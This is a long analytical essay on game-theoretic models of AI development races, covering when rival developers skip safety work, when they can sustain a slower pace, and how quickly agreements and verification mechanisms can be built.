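When the prize is near, market income and safety costs hardly matter, and two simple thresholds describe the race. The lower one shows when teams would be better off if all of them were safe. Two safe teams get B/(2W) each per step. Two unsafe teams get s times as much if they avoid disaster, which they do with probability 1 − p_r. Safety is therefore better for both when 1 > s(1 − p_r), or

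p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For s = 1.5, this is a risk of 0.33.

The upper threshold shows when teams will in fact become safe. Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to imitate more successful ones. Safety then spreads more easily than unsafe development if a safe team would earn more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe team gets B/(2W) against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team that avoids disaster gets sB/W against a safe rival and sB/(2W) against an unsafe one, which add up to 3s times the safe team's total. Safety spreads when 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

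p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, this is a risk of 0.78.

Han and colleagues call risks between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, where all the teams would gain from safety but imitation leads them away from it. A regulator that enforces safety there makes them better off. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that teams become safe without a regulator. Below 0.33, enforcing safety leaves them with less money. At a risk of 0.2, for example, two unsafe teams expect 60 each from the prize per step, while two safe teams get 50 each.

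The dilemma zone contains two problems. Against a safe rival, a team expects s(1 − p_r)B/W if it is unsafe and B/(2W) if it is safe, so it gains by being unsafe only if the risk is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. When the risk is between 0.33 and 0.67, a team would be unsafe even if it were certain that its rival would be safe, so a mechanism has to change the payoffs. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a team would stay safe if it were sure its rival would too, so reliable inspection might be enough.

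More teams widen the zone. With N teams, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For s = 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.88 with three and 0.94 with five. One unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams usually mean more danger, but in their model this is because each team cuts its own safety further.

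### Why a distant prize can favor risk-taking

When the prize is far away, the dilemma can reverse. Suppose W is still 1,000,000 and p_fo is still 0.5, but the disaster risk is only 0.2. Against a safe rival, a team expects about 0.97 per step if it is unsafe and 1.0 if it is safe. Against an unsafe rival, it expects about 1.2 if it is unsafe and 1.8 if it is safe. Safety is better in both cases, so both teams choose it and get 1.0 each, although they would get 1.2 each if both were unsafe.

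Teams in this position are too cautious, because monitoring exposes them to punishment for risks that would have benefited them. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking here, for instance by monitoring less. A rule written for a near prize could therefore do harm if the prize turns out to be far away.

This conclusion depends on the model defining welfare as the average payoff of the teams. That average excludes users and bystanders, so an accident that hurts the public lowers welfare in the model only if it also lowers a team's payoff.

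Part of the late dilemma also depends on an omission in the payoff formula. Han and colleagues find that, without monitoring, conditionally safe teams prevail over unsafe ones at any risk above 0.25, although universal safety yields a higher payoff only above 0.5. But a conditionally safe team that meets an unsafe rival copies it from the second step onwards, and the formula gives it an unsafe team's income without the risk of disaster. If the formula included that risk, the threshold for conditionally safe teams would rise to 0.5 and the dilemma would disappear. The example with monitoring is unaffected because neither team in it is conditionally safe.

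### Steps left and months left

W is a number of steps and does not specify how long each step takes. At one step a month, 100 steps take more than eight years, and at one a day they take a little over three months. The payoffs per step are the same in both cases, so the incentive to sprint is too. If automated research doubled every team's speed and changed nothing else, the model would not predict a sprint where it hadn't before.

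Companies earn money from their products by the month, not by the research step. Suppose the teams share an income of 4 a month. The prize of 10,000 is then worth more per month than the market once fewer than 2,500 months remain, however many steps those months contain. In this version, faster progress does lead to a sprint, because it brings the prize nearer in time while monthly income stays the same. The units are invented, so the 2,500 months are not a forecast, but the example suggests that no particular rate of progress turns competition into a sprint. A rate that is harmless when the prize is far off can be dangerous when it is close, and a growing market for existing products makes a sprint less tempting.

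Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes a version in which W is only an average. After each step, the race has a fixed probability of needing another one. If that probability is 99 percent, the race lasts 100 steps on average. This removes the need to know exactly when the race will end, but the expected number of remaining steps never falls. If the race is still going after 500 steps, the teams still expect another 100. A model of a sprint that begins partway through a race would need the probability to fall as teams advance.

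Teams' beliefs about how close they are to the prize may matter more than the actual distance. Han and colleagues note that rhetoric about how close AGI is could strongly influence a race. A company that wrongly thinks it is 100 steps from the prize has the same reason to sprint as one that really is. People who argue for pacing by warning that very powerful systems are months away therefore also give every competitor a reason to hurry.

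### How much depends on the assumptions

The thresholds imply a surprising tolerance for risk. Roussel and colleagues put the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 15 percent. If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, that risk is well below the 0.33 threshold, so the teams are better off without regulation. The risk would fall in the dilemma zone only if skipping safety made a team less than about 1.18 times as fast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control because they could not bear to lag behind a rival, but in the model, accepting such a risk can be best for everyone.

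Unsafe development can be the best choice because a team that causes a disaster loses only what it has earned. If that team lost a further 100 a step, as much as the whole prize, two unsafe teams would each expect 75(1 − p_r) − 100p_r. This is less than the 50 each would get from safety if the risk exceeds 25/175, or about 0.14, so a 15 percent risk would be just inside the dilemma zone. A catastrophe that killed large numbers of people would lower the threshold much further.

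In their supplement, Han and colleagues consider disasters that spread. When an unsafe team has one, its safe rival also loses some or all of its payoff. This leaves the thresholds for a near prize unchanged, but only because the safe rival was about to lose the race and had almost no payoff left. With 100 steps to go, a safe team gets 1.8 a step against an unsafe rival, compared with 51 against a safe one. The variant still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

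Another assumption is that unsafe behavior does not affect W. Han and colleagues point out that accidents could lengthen a race, for example by making people distrust AI. That would make skipping safety less attractive. They also treat the race as a single contest, although AGI may require solving several problems with different timescales, and a developer could sprint on one while working patiently on another.

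Imitation is the least realistic assumption for frontier AI. In the simulations, 100 teams copy the strategies that have earned more, but frontier AI has a handful of developers that try to anticipate one another. These developers can also choose speeds between the two extremes, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. For developers that plan ahead, the boundary at 0.67, where they stop wanting to cheat a rival they trust, is probably more useful than the one at 0.78.

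### Sanctions and voluntary commitments

A regulator would need to know the disaster risk and the speed advantage to act only in the dilemma zone. Han concedes that such data are usually missing early in a technology's development, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. If the regulator guesses wrong, it either fails to curb a sprint or suppresses useful work.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares two ways of acting without this knowledge, both simulated by Han's group. In the first, other teams punish every unsafe team by slowing it down, and lose some speed themselves. This reduces unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone, but also at low risk, where the teams would have gained from going faster. In the second, teams can promise to be safe, and only those that break the promise face punishment. This substantially reduces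 unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone without over-regulating the low-risk zone.

The voluntary version works better because it relies on the teams' own choices instead of the regulator's guess about the risk zone. If the risk is low, few teams gain from promising to act safely, so few can be punished for breaking a promise. If the risk is high enough that teams do better when they all act safely, they have a reason to commit. Han recommends letting companies stay out without penalty. That suits a simulation in which a disaster hurts only the racers, but when a disaster can hurt everyone, a developer that declines to promise may be the one that most needs a limit.

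### Players in experiments and wargames

People respond to danger less neatly than the thresholds predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played a short version of the race in pairs. Unsafe players again moved 1.5 times as fast, and the winner got 100 points. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A player who won after being unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

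The theory predicts clearly different behavior at the two higher risk levels. At 90 percent, the only stable strategy among those the study considers is to start safe and copy the rival, while at 60 percent players do better to start unsafe. The experimenters preregistered this comparison and found no significant difference. Players often chose unsafe development even at 90 percent. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

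When a player had just been safe and was level with the rival, the odds that the player would be unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had been unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this is weaker, reaching statistical significance only when the analysis accounts for each player's opening move. The experimenters looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against treating either as cause and effect.

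If the patterns hold up, a sprint could start without any change in the prize, when one developer cuts corners and the others follow. The experiment can't show whether a nearer prize would make this more likely, because every pair faced the same prize and the same expected number of rounds.

Wargames come closer to the real situation, since the prize gets nearer as players develop their technology. In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, participants play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. The study appeared in February 2025, so the games date from 2024 or earlier, before AI led any substantial part of the companies' research. Facilitators who have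 watched dozens of games can recognize recurring patterns, but their experience cannot replace a comparison between games with a near prize and games with a distant one.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris, set in 2026, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, each team was racing to build AGI, and the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The American team was trying to slow its rival, which a state can do without giving up its own safety work. The session is therefore better evidence that a race can raise the risk of other conflicts than that it leads developers to drop their precautions.

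Exercises at the research organization RAND bear more directly on how close the prize seems. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had to respond to the development of an AGI. That judgment depended on what they took AGI to be. Participants who thought it would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This resembles a sprint in which competitors skip safety tests, except that here the government would skip its own procedures. But the participants brought their own ideas of AGI to the exercise, so those who already favored aggressive policies may also have been the most inclined to see AGI as a prize that only one country could win.

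## When rivals can hold each other to a slower pace

The race that Han and colleagues describe has a finish line, and near it each team does better by skipping safety work, whatever its rival does. Rivals have more power over each other in a race without a finish line, because a firm that speeds up faces the other's response for as long as both survive. Fudenberg and Koh study such a race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated September 24, 2026, twelve days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

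### A race against a moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, its top speed, and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total distance it has covered. A safety threshold, which can be read as the highest capability that anyone knows how to control, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. When either is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard rate*, λ, measures this danger. At a rate of 0.9, the chance of a disaster in the next hundredth of a unit of time is about 0.9 percent.

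Until a disaster happens, firm i earns exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that gains 0.1 in capability earns about 22 percent more, and an equal gain by its rival reduces its earnings by about 10 percent. If both gain 0.1, each earns about 11 percent more. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, and the hazard rate above it is constant. If both race forever, each expects total profits of 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times its current profit. If both pace at speed g, they avoid all risk but grow more slowly, and each expects 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is worth more when

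λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the risk that pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth it gives up. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the firms give up growth of 0.5. At a hazard rate of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.345. At a rate of 0.3, pacing is still worth 0.400 but racing is worth 0.435.

When risk is below this cutoff, no threat can hold the firms to a slower pace, even though each sees everything the other does and could respond at once. A firm that races from a tie stays at the frontier, so its rival cannot add to the danger, and the worst the rival can do to its profits is to race as well. Racing therefore guarantees the firm at least what it would get if both raced, which is more than it would get from pacing, so both firms race.

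A firm that is ahead faces a higher cutoff. If it slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α without the benefit of a slower rival. It may still gain by slowing, because the leader alone determines how far the frontier is above the threshold. Theorem 1 combines the two cutoffs for equilibria in which each firm's plan depends only on the current state of the race and is the best reply to the other's plan from every position.

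| Hazard rate | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If the risk grows with distance from the threshold, the theorem uses an "effective" hazard rate, the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the growing risk does.

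In the middle range, the obstacle is trust, and some AI leaders talk as though they are in that range. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report that when Hassabis was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

The "pacing only" result rules out a plan to race from every position, because a firm with a lead would abandon it. It does not rule out racing when the firms are exactly level, since neither can then reduce the danger by slowing alone. In a version where firms can hide their progress for a while, Fudenberg and Koh find that joint racing remains possible at any level of risk, if each firm's plan has to be a best reply only to what the other actually does.

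The short game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also has the three ranges, even though its race is not endless, if players must be always safe or always unsafe. Only unsafe play is stable when the chance of losing everything is below about 52 percent, only safe play is stable above 92 percent, and both are stable in between. Two of the groups in the experiment faced risks of 60 and 90 percent, both in the middle range, which may be one reason the experimenters found no significant difference between them.

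### What a leader gives up by slowing first

In this model, pacing starts when the leader lets its rival catch up. Suppose the leader is level with the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, and the effective hazard rate is 0.9. If the leader races, it expects 0.345 times its current profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up and both then race, it expects 0.340. If the rival instead joins it in pacing once they are level, it expects 0.370. The leader therefore gains by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17 percent likely to join.

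A longer lead takes longer to give away. At the same hazard rate, a leader on the threshold does better to keep racing if it is more than about 0.29 ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite, that a longer lead increases safety, because their leader can use the lead to take precautions and still win. Here, every bit of lead the leader keeps adds to its payoff.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Cash would not work, because a leader paying in installments would stop once it was far enough ahead, and a laggard paid a lump sum could go on racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. If both the near-term benefits of AI and the stakes of being first are high, the laggard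 must be close enough to force a deal, but not so close that it would rather compete.

Stafford and Trager base the idea on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear power to states that forgo nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build these weapons but only nine have, though some of the others rely on an ally's weapons for protection. Civilian nuclear power is also easier to separate from weapons than useful AI research is from dangerous AI research.

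### How fast is too fast

Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1, so their cutoffs do not show directly how fast progress can be before pacing breaks down. The two formulas below undo that normalization to show this limit. They rearrange Theorem 1 for a constant hazard rate and do not appear in the paper.

Let v be the firms' top speed and γ the speed of safety work, both in capability points per year. Pacing then costs the firms growth of (v − γ)(α − β) a year, and they can sustain it only if the hazard rate is at least that high. Pacing therefore fails when

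v > γ + λ/(α − β).

In the same way, racing stops being an equilibrium when

v < γ + λ/α.

Suppose safety advances by 1 point a year, the hazard rate is 0.1 a year, α is 0.2, β is 0.1 and r is 0.3. The limits are then 2 and 1.5 points a year. If the firms can go faster than 2 points a year, they will race. If their maximum pace is between 1.5 and 2, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is below 1.5, a firm with a lead would slow down voluntarily.

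Whether firms can sustain a slower pace depends on how fast they could move, not on how fast they are moving. For example, two firms might be moving at 1 point a year under an agreement that is sustainable only while their top speed stays within a limit of 2. If automated research raises their top speed from 1.8 to 2.2, the agreement becomes unsustainable, even though neither firm has sped up or broken a promise. Speeding up safety work by the same proportion does not solve this. If automation makes everything 1.5 times as fast, the top speed rises from 1.8 to 2.7, while the limit rises only from 2 to 2.5.

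More intense rivalry raises the upper limit. If β rises from 0.1 to 0.15, so that each firm loses more when its rival advances, the limit goes from 2 to 3. Firms then gain less from advancing together, so they give up less by pacing together. The lower limit stays at 1.5, so trust decides the outcome over a wider range of speeds.

Nobody can yet calculate these limits for real companies, because safety progress has no agreed unit and the hazard rate is unknown and may not be constant. If danger grows with distance from the threshold, a faster race becomes dangerous sooner, which partly offsets the temptation to join it.

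### The point past which willing rivals race on

Firms that could have paced may wait too long to start. Take the earlier values, with r = 3, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard rate of 0.9, and suppose two tied firms are already a distance D above the threshold. They have to pause for D/g before safety catches up. Their profits do not grow during the pause, and their existing systems remain dangerous. A joint pause followed by pacing is worth

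0.256 + 0.144 × exp(−7.8D).

Racing is worth 0.345 at any distance D above the threshold, and pacing is worth the same when D is about 0.062. Beyond that point, both firms do better by continuing to race, although both would have chosen to pace if they had started at the threshold.

Better trust or inspection would not lead the two firms to pause. Even a perfectly enforceable agreement to pause would lower both firms' expected profits, so neither would want to sign it. Only a party with more at stake than those profits, such as a government, would have a reason to impose the pause.

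Greater danger can either raise or lower the maximum distance at which firms are willing to stop. That distance is 0.14 at a hazard rate of 2 and 0.17 at a rate of 5, but it falls to 0.11 at a rate of 20 because the firms are so unlikely to survive the pause. A warning that existing systems are extremely dangerous could therefore make some developers less willing to wait.

The result depends on existing systems staying dangerous during a pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both firms stop. Under that assumption, a joint stop is still worthwhile for firms that have gone too far. Which assumption fits AI better depends on the danger. A model might escape during training, which is a risk of development, but a model that thousands of people can misuse remains dangerous after development stops.

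### How quickly a rival must notice a breach

So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's speed immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a new model stays internal for a fixed time L, and only then becomes visible, earns money and adds to the danger. Each firm paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and races forever once it sees a breach. A firm that cheats can therefore race unseen for time L, and it keeps a lead of (1 − g)L after its rival responds.

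With the same values as before, cheating is worth

0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L),

compared with 0.400 for pacing. If discovery is immediate, cheating yields only 0.345. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61, and with a longer lag pacing collapses. A hazard rate of 1 or more removes the limit altogether, because even a cheat that nobody ever discovered would then expose the cheater to more risk than it was worth.

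Neither result has a natural unit of time. If we read the discount rate of 3 as 30 percent a year, each unit is ten years and the hazard rate is 9 percent a year. A firm that races at the original top speed then adds 20 percent a year to its own profits and takes 10 percent a year from its rival's. The table shows what happens if the top speed rises while safety work continues at its old rate. The figures come from applying the paper's formulas to invented inputs, so they are not forecasts.

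| Top speed, as a share of the original | Longest joint race from which the firms would still turn back | Longest detection lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.2 years | 6.1 years |
| 110 percent | 9 months | 2.6 years |
| 120 percent | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| 130 percent | 2 months | 6 months |
| 140 percent | None | None |

A 10 percent increase in top speed more than halves the lag that an agreement can tolerate. Monitoring that is good enough today could therefore soon fail, even if the inspectors do their work just as well. METR's figures imply that companies' internal models are two to six months ahead of their public ones. With these inputs, a lag of that size would be far below the limit in the first row, but a six-month lag would almost reach the limit in the fourth.

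A lag short enough to deter cheating may still be too long for the damage to be repaired. In the first row, a firm that raced in secret for the full 6.1 years would push the frontier 0.30 above the threshold, about five times the distance from which tied firms would turn back. The race that follows is permanent. The threat of that race keeps the firms honest, but a false alarm could also start one that neither wants. The model avoids this problem by assuming that inspections are always accurate.

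Rivals also need time to act on what they find. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between two rivals, calculates the follower's response window by subtracting the implementation delay from the catch-up time. If catching up takes twelve months and a response takes nine to put into effect, the window is three months. Growth in computing power shortens this window. The analysis counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the security risk of letting a rival look inside, which Coe and Vaynman (2020) regard as the main reason arms control is rare.

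Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal work. Anthropic has begun to do this. In their model, however, this helps only if the rival learns what the evaluators find.

### Two firms, a known risk and steady safety work

A third developer could undo an agreement between the other two. The danger depends only on the highest capability that anyone has, so if the third keeps racing, the two that slow down give up profit without becoming any safer. More firms may also worsen the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative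 expected value for them.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard rate. If they disagree about it, the less worried firm decides the outcome. Suppose the true rate is 0.9 but one firm believes it is 0.4. That firm expects to do better by racing than by pacing, so it races, and no threat from its rival will change its mind. Evidence about the danger could therefore help an agreement more than inspectors could, if it persuades the less worried firm.

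Even a shared estimate of the overall risk may not be enough. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Spread evenly over three years, that risk gives a hazard rate of about 5.4 percent a year. Over five years, the rate is about 3.3 percent. In the first row of the table above, pacing requires a rate of at least 5 percent, so the firms could pace in the three-year case but not in the five-year case.

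In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. If pacing lets companies move staff to safety work, the threshold would rise faster during a slowdown, and pacing would be easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 roughly doubles the distance from which tied firms would still turn back, from 0.06 to 0.13. But some safety research needs stronger models to study, which is partly why Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. If safety work stalled whenever frontier models stopped improving, a pause would only prolong the danger.

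Firms in the model lose only their own future income in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would generally be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Firms that ignore this harm can cooperate in ways that are still dangerous. If they are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns developing above the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Each lets the other advance because it expects its own turn later. Such an agreement reduces competition but still exposes everyone else to a risk that pacing would avoid.

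The model's most questionable assumption may be that the race never ends. The firms restrain each other because each fears years of racing. If the first to build AGI could dominate its rivals permanently, that threat would weaken as AGI came closer, because a firm about to win would have little future competition to fear. The model probably fits best while developers still expect to compete for years.

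### When waiting brings knowledge

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up in every period. It can deploy the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy the technology without risk and wins the race. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster and a smaller amount, e, if its rival wins the race, where e measures the enmity between them.

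Rivals with little enmity can hold back without an agreement, because each would rather risk losing than risk a disaster. Let e be their enmity, measured as how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Under certain conditions on the other values, neither state takes any risk if e(1 − σ₁) is no more than 2δ₁. Here 1 − σ₁ is the chance that an attempt with the weaker version settles the race, and δ₁ is the chance that a state that understands that version well causes a disaster with it. If these chances are one in eight and one in a hundred, both states wait as long as losing is no more than about a sixth as bad as a disaster.

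Safety research has a less predictable effect here than in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. The laggard waits if the risk is between 17 and 20 percent, and the leader also waits if it is above about 20 percent. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy that version, which would raise the overall chance of disaster. A cut from 16 to 5 percent would not raise it, because both states already deploy at 16 percent. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to hold back a partial improvement until they can make the technology much safer.

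Fudenberg and Koh do not find this problem because they assume everything below their threshold is perfectly safe. Real AI systems will probably still carry some risk after each improvement, so the possibility is worth taking seriously. However, Stafford and colleagues hold the speed of research fixed, so the problem concerns only the decision to deploy a technology.

They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A laggard may deploy before it knows how to do so safely if it badly wants to avoid losing and its weaker technology has a good chance of working. If such a laggard catches up, it becomes more careful because it can reach the same performance at less risk. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, it waits instead, and the danger rises when it catches up. Export controls that keep a determined rival slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous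 than leaving it alone or holding it much further back.

### When rivals' strength is hidden

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the race of Armstrong and colleagues by adding luck. Each state's score, k, is still its capability minus its safety level, but the higher score no longer wins for certain. State i beats state j with probability

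exp(m·k_i) / (exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)).

The number m is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with high enmity, in which openness makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the extreme case, where the slightest lead is certain to win, and so found that public knowledge could make a race more dangerous.

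A race may become more decisive as it nears its end, when developers know which steps remain. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the remaining work would take. It then spent heavily to finish sooner and went ahead with the first test, despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The outbreak and spread of the war could also explain this change, so the case is more an illustration of the theory than a test. If the theory is right, publishing rivals' capabilities is safest early in a race.

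Secrecy has dangers too. In the 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force estimated that they could have hundreds by 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000.

These findings are compatible with the case for fast detection in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because the two papers concern different information. Pacing requires each firm to know whether its rival is keeping to the agreed speed, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues study what happens when a state learns how strong its rival is. A single inspection may reveal both, but an evaluator could, for example, report only whether a company had exceeded a limit and keep its scores confidential.

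### Trust when stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm races until it stops for good, and learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each would prefer to stop second, because it would then keep a small advantage. If the delay is short, that advantage is too small to be worth much extra danger, and the firms soon stop. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its rival to notice in time that it has stopped. However, faster detection can do harm if firms doubt each other's good sense.

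Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that the rival would never stop, whatever it learned. The firms can cooperate either by stopping together on a fixed date or by having one stop first in the hope that the other follows. Faster news helps a firm that stops first. But it also means that a firm loses less by ignoring the fixed date and waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

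In the example, a disaster strikes after one unit of time on average if the firms race, and each firm believes there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. That little trust is enough only because racing is so dangerous. If news takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive on average, the firms can stop together on a fixed date. If it takes less than about 0.56 units, stopping first is worth the risk. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, both race until disaster. Inspectors who cut the average delay from 3 units to 1 would therefore destroy a working agreement.

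## How long a mechanism takes to build, and the latest date to start

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that race for too long pass a point beyond which neither wants to turn back. An agreement between them has to be working before they reach that point. The *latest effective date* is the last day on which a mechanism could begin to work and still change the outcome, and *lead time* is the time from the decision to build the mechanism until it works. Subtracting the lead time from the latest effective date gives the latest date to start. If a limit must be working by January 2029 and takes 24 months to build, somebody has to decide by January 2027 to build it.

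How late a mechanism can start and still work depends on the mechanism. A government could still impose a pause after it is too late for a voluntary agreement to work. A rule against releasing a dangerous model can start as late as the day before its release, but a rule against building the model has to start before developers train it.

### The stages of lead time

Building a mechanism has five stages. The first is a political decision, in which the firms or governments whose backing is essential commit to the project. In the next three, the parties negotiate the limit, engineers and inspectors build the means of verification, and legislatures enact the law or ratify the treaty. The last stage, first enforcement, ends when an authority is checking developers and can penalize a breach.

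These stages can overlap. Suppose the political decision takes 3 months, negotiation 12, verification 18, ratification 6 and first enforcement 3. Done one after another, they take 42 months. If work on verification starts at the same time as the negotiations, the two together take 18 months and the total falls to 30. If engineers start early enough to finish when the negotiators do, verification adds no time and the total is 24. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were in effect asking for this early start.

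The political decision is the hardest stage to predict. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that most policymakers were hard to persuade in earlier years because AI's radical effects had not yet appeared. He worries that even the newer policies are at least a year behind the technology. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the scenario *AI 2040* recommends, the United States and China agree to avoid a race only in 2029, "in the nick of time".

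A crisis can shorten this stage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks as signs that severe threats can bring quick cooperation, even between rivals. They add that states might still cooperate only if they can verify one another's compliance. A frightening incident could therefore make states willing to act within weeks without bringing the engineering any closer to completion.

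Leicht and Singer expect that even once the industry has a common standard and a way to check it, the government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation, write the industry's consensus into law so that nobody defects, and eventually extend it abroad. Negotiators also need a rule that is both verifiable and effective. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the number of operations used in training could be perfectly verifiable and still fail to prevent the harm that worries policymakers.

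### Which methods of verification are ready

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six ways to verify compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. They call these *layers* because each could in principle work alone and would back up the others.

| Layer | How it works | State of readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to use |
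| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Has precedents, and a state may be able to act alone |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data that passes between chips | Needs suitable devices, methods of analysis and small computing clusters that both sides trust |
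| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help show whether chips are doing more work than their owner declares | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for faked records |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Needs much more secure designs, and perhaps the replacement of millions of chips |

States could use the first three layers at short notice, since these rely on people and need little new technology. Nobody knows how reliable they would be, because a government that wanted to cheat could confine the secret to a few carefully watched employees. The layers may also weaken if AI systems take over most of the research, because fewer people would know what a company is doing. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and each of them could have exposed a violation. Some people, such as managers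 and the staff who build data centers, would still know after automation, but these checks may work least well when progress is fastest.

Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Chips are the hardest to secure. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in chips already sold. Taps and sensors look more practical, since inspectors could fit some versions to existing data centers.

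Money can shorten only part of this work. Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting the tools, then having expert attackers try to defeat them, before manufacturing them in quantity. As of early 2025, most of the problems they list were receiving little or no attention. One approach, which uses secure devices attached to chips, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

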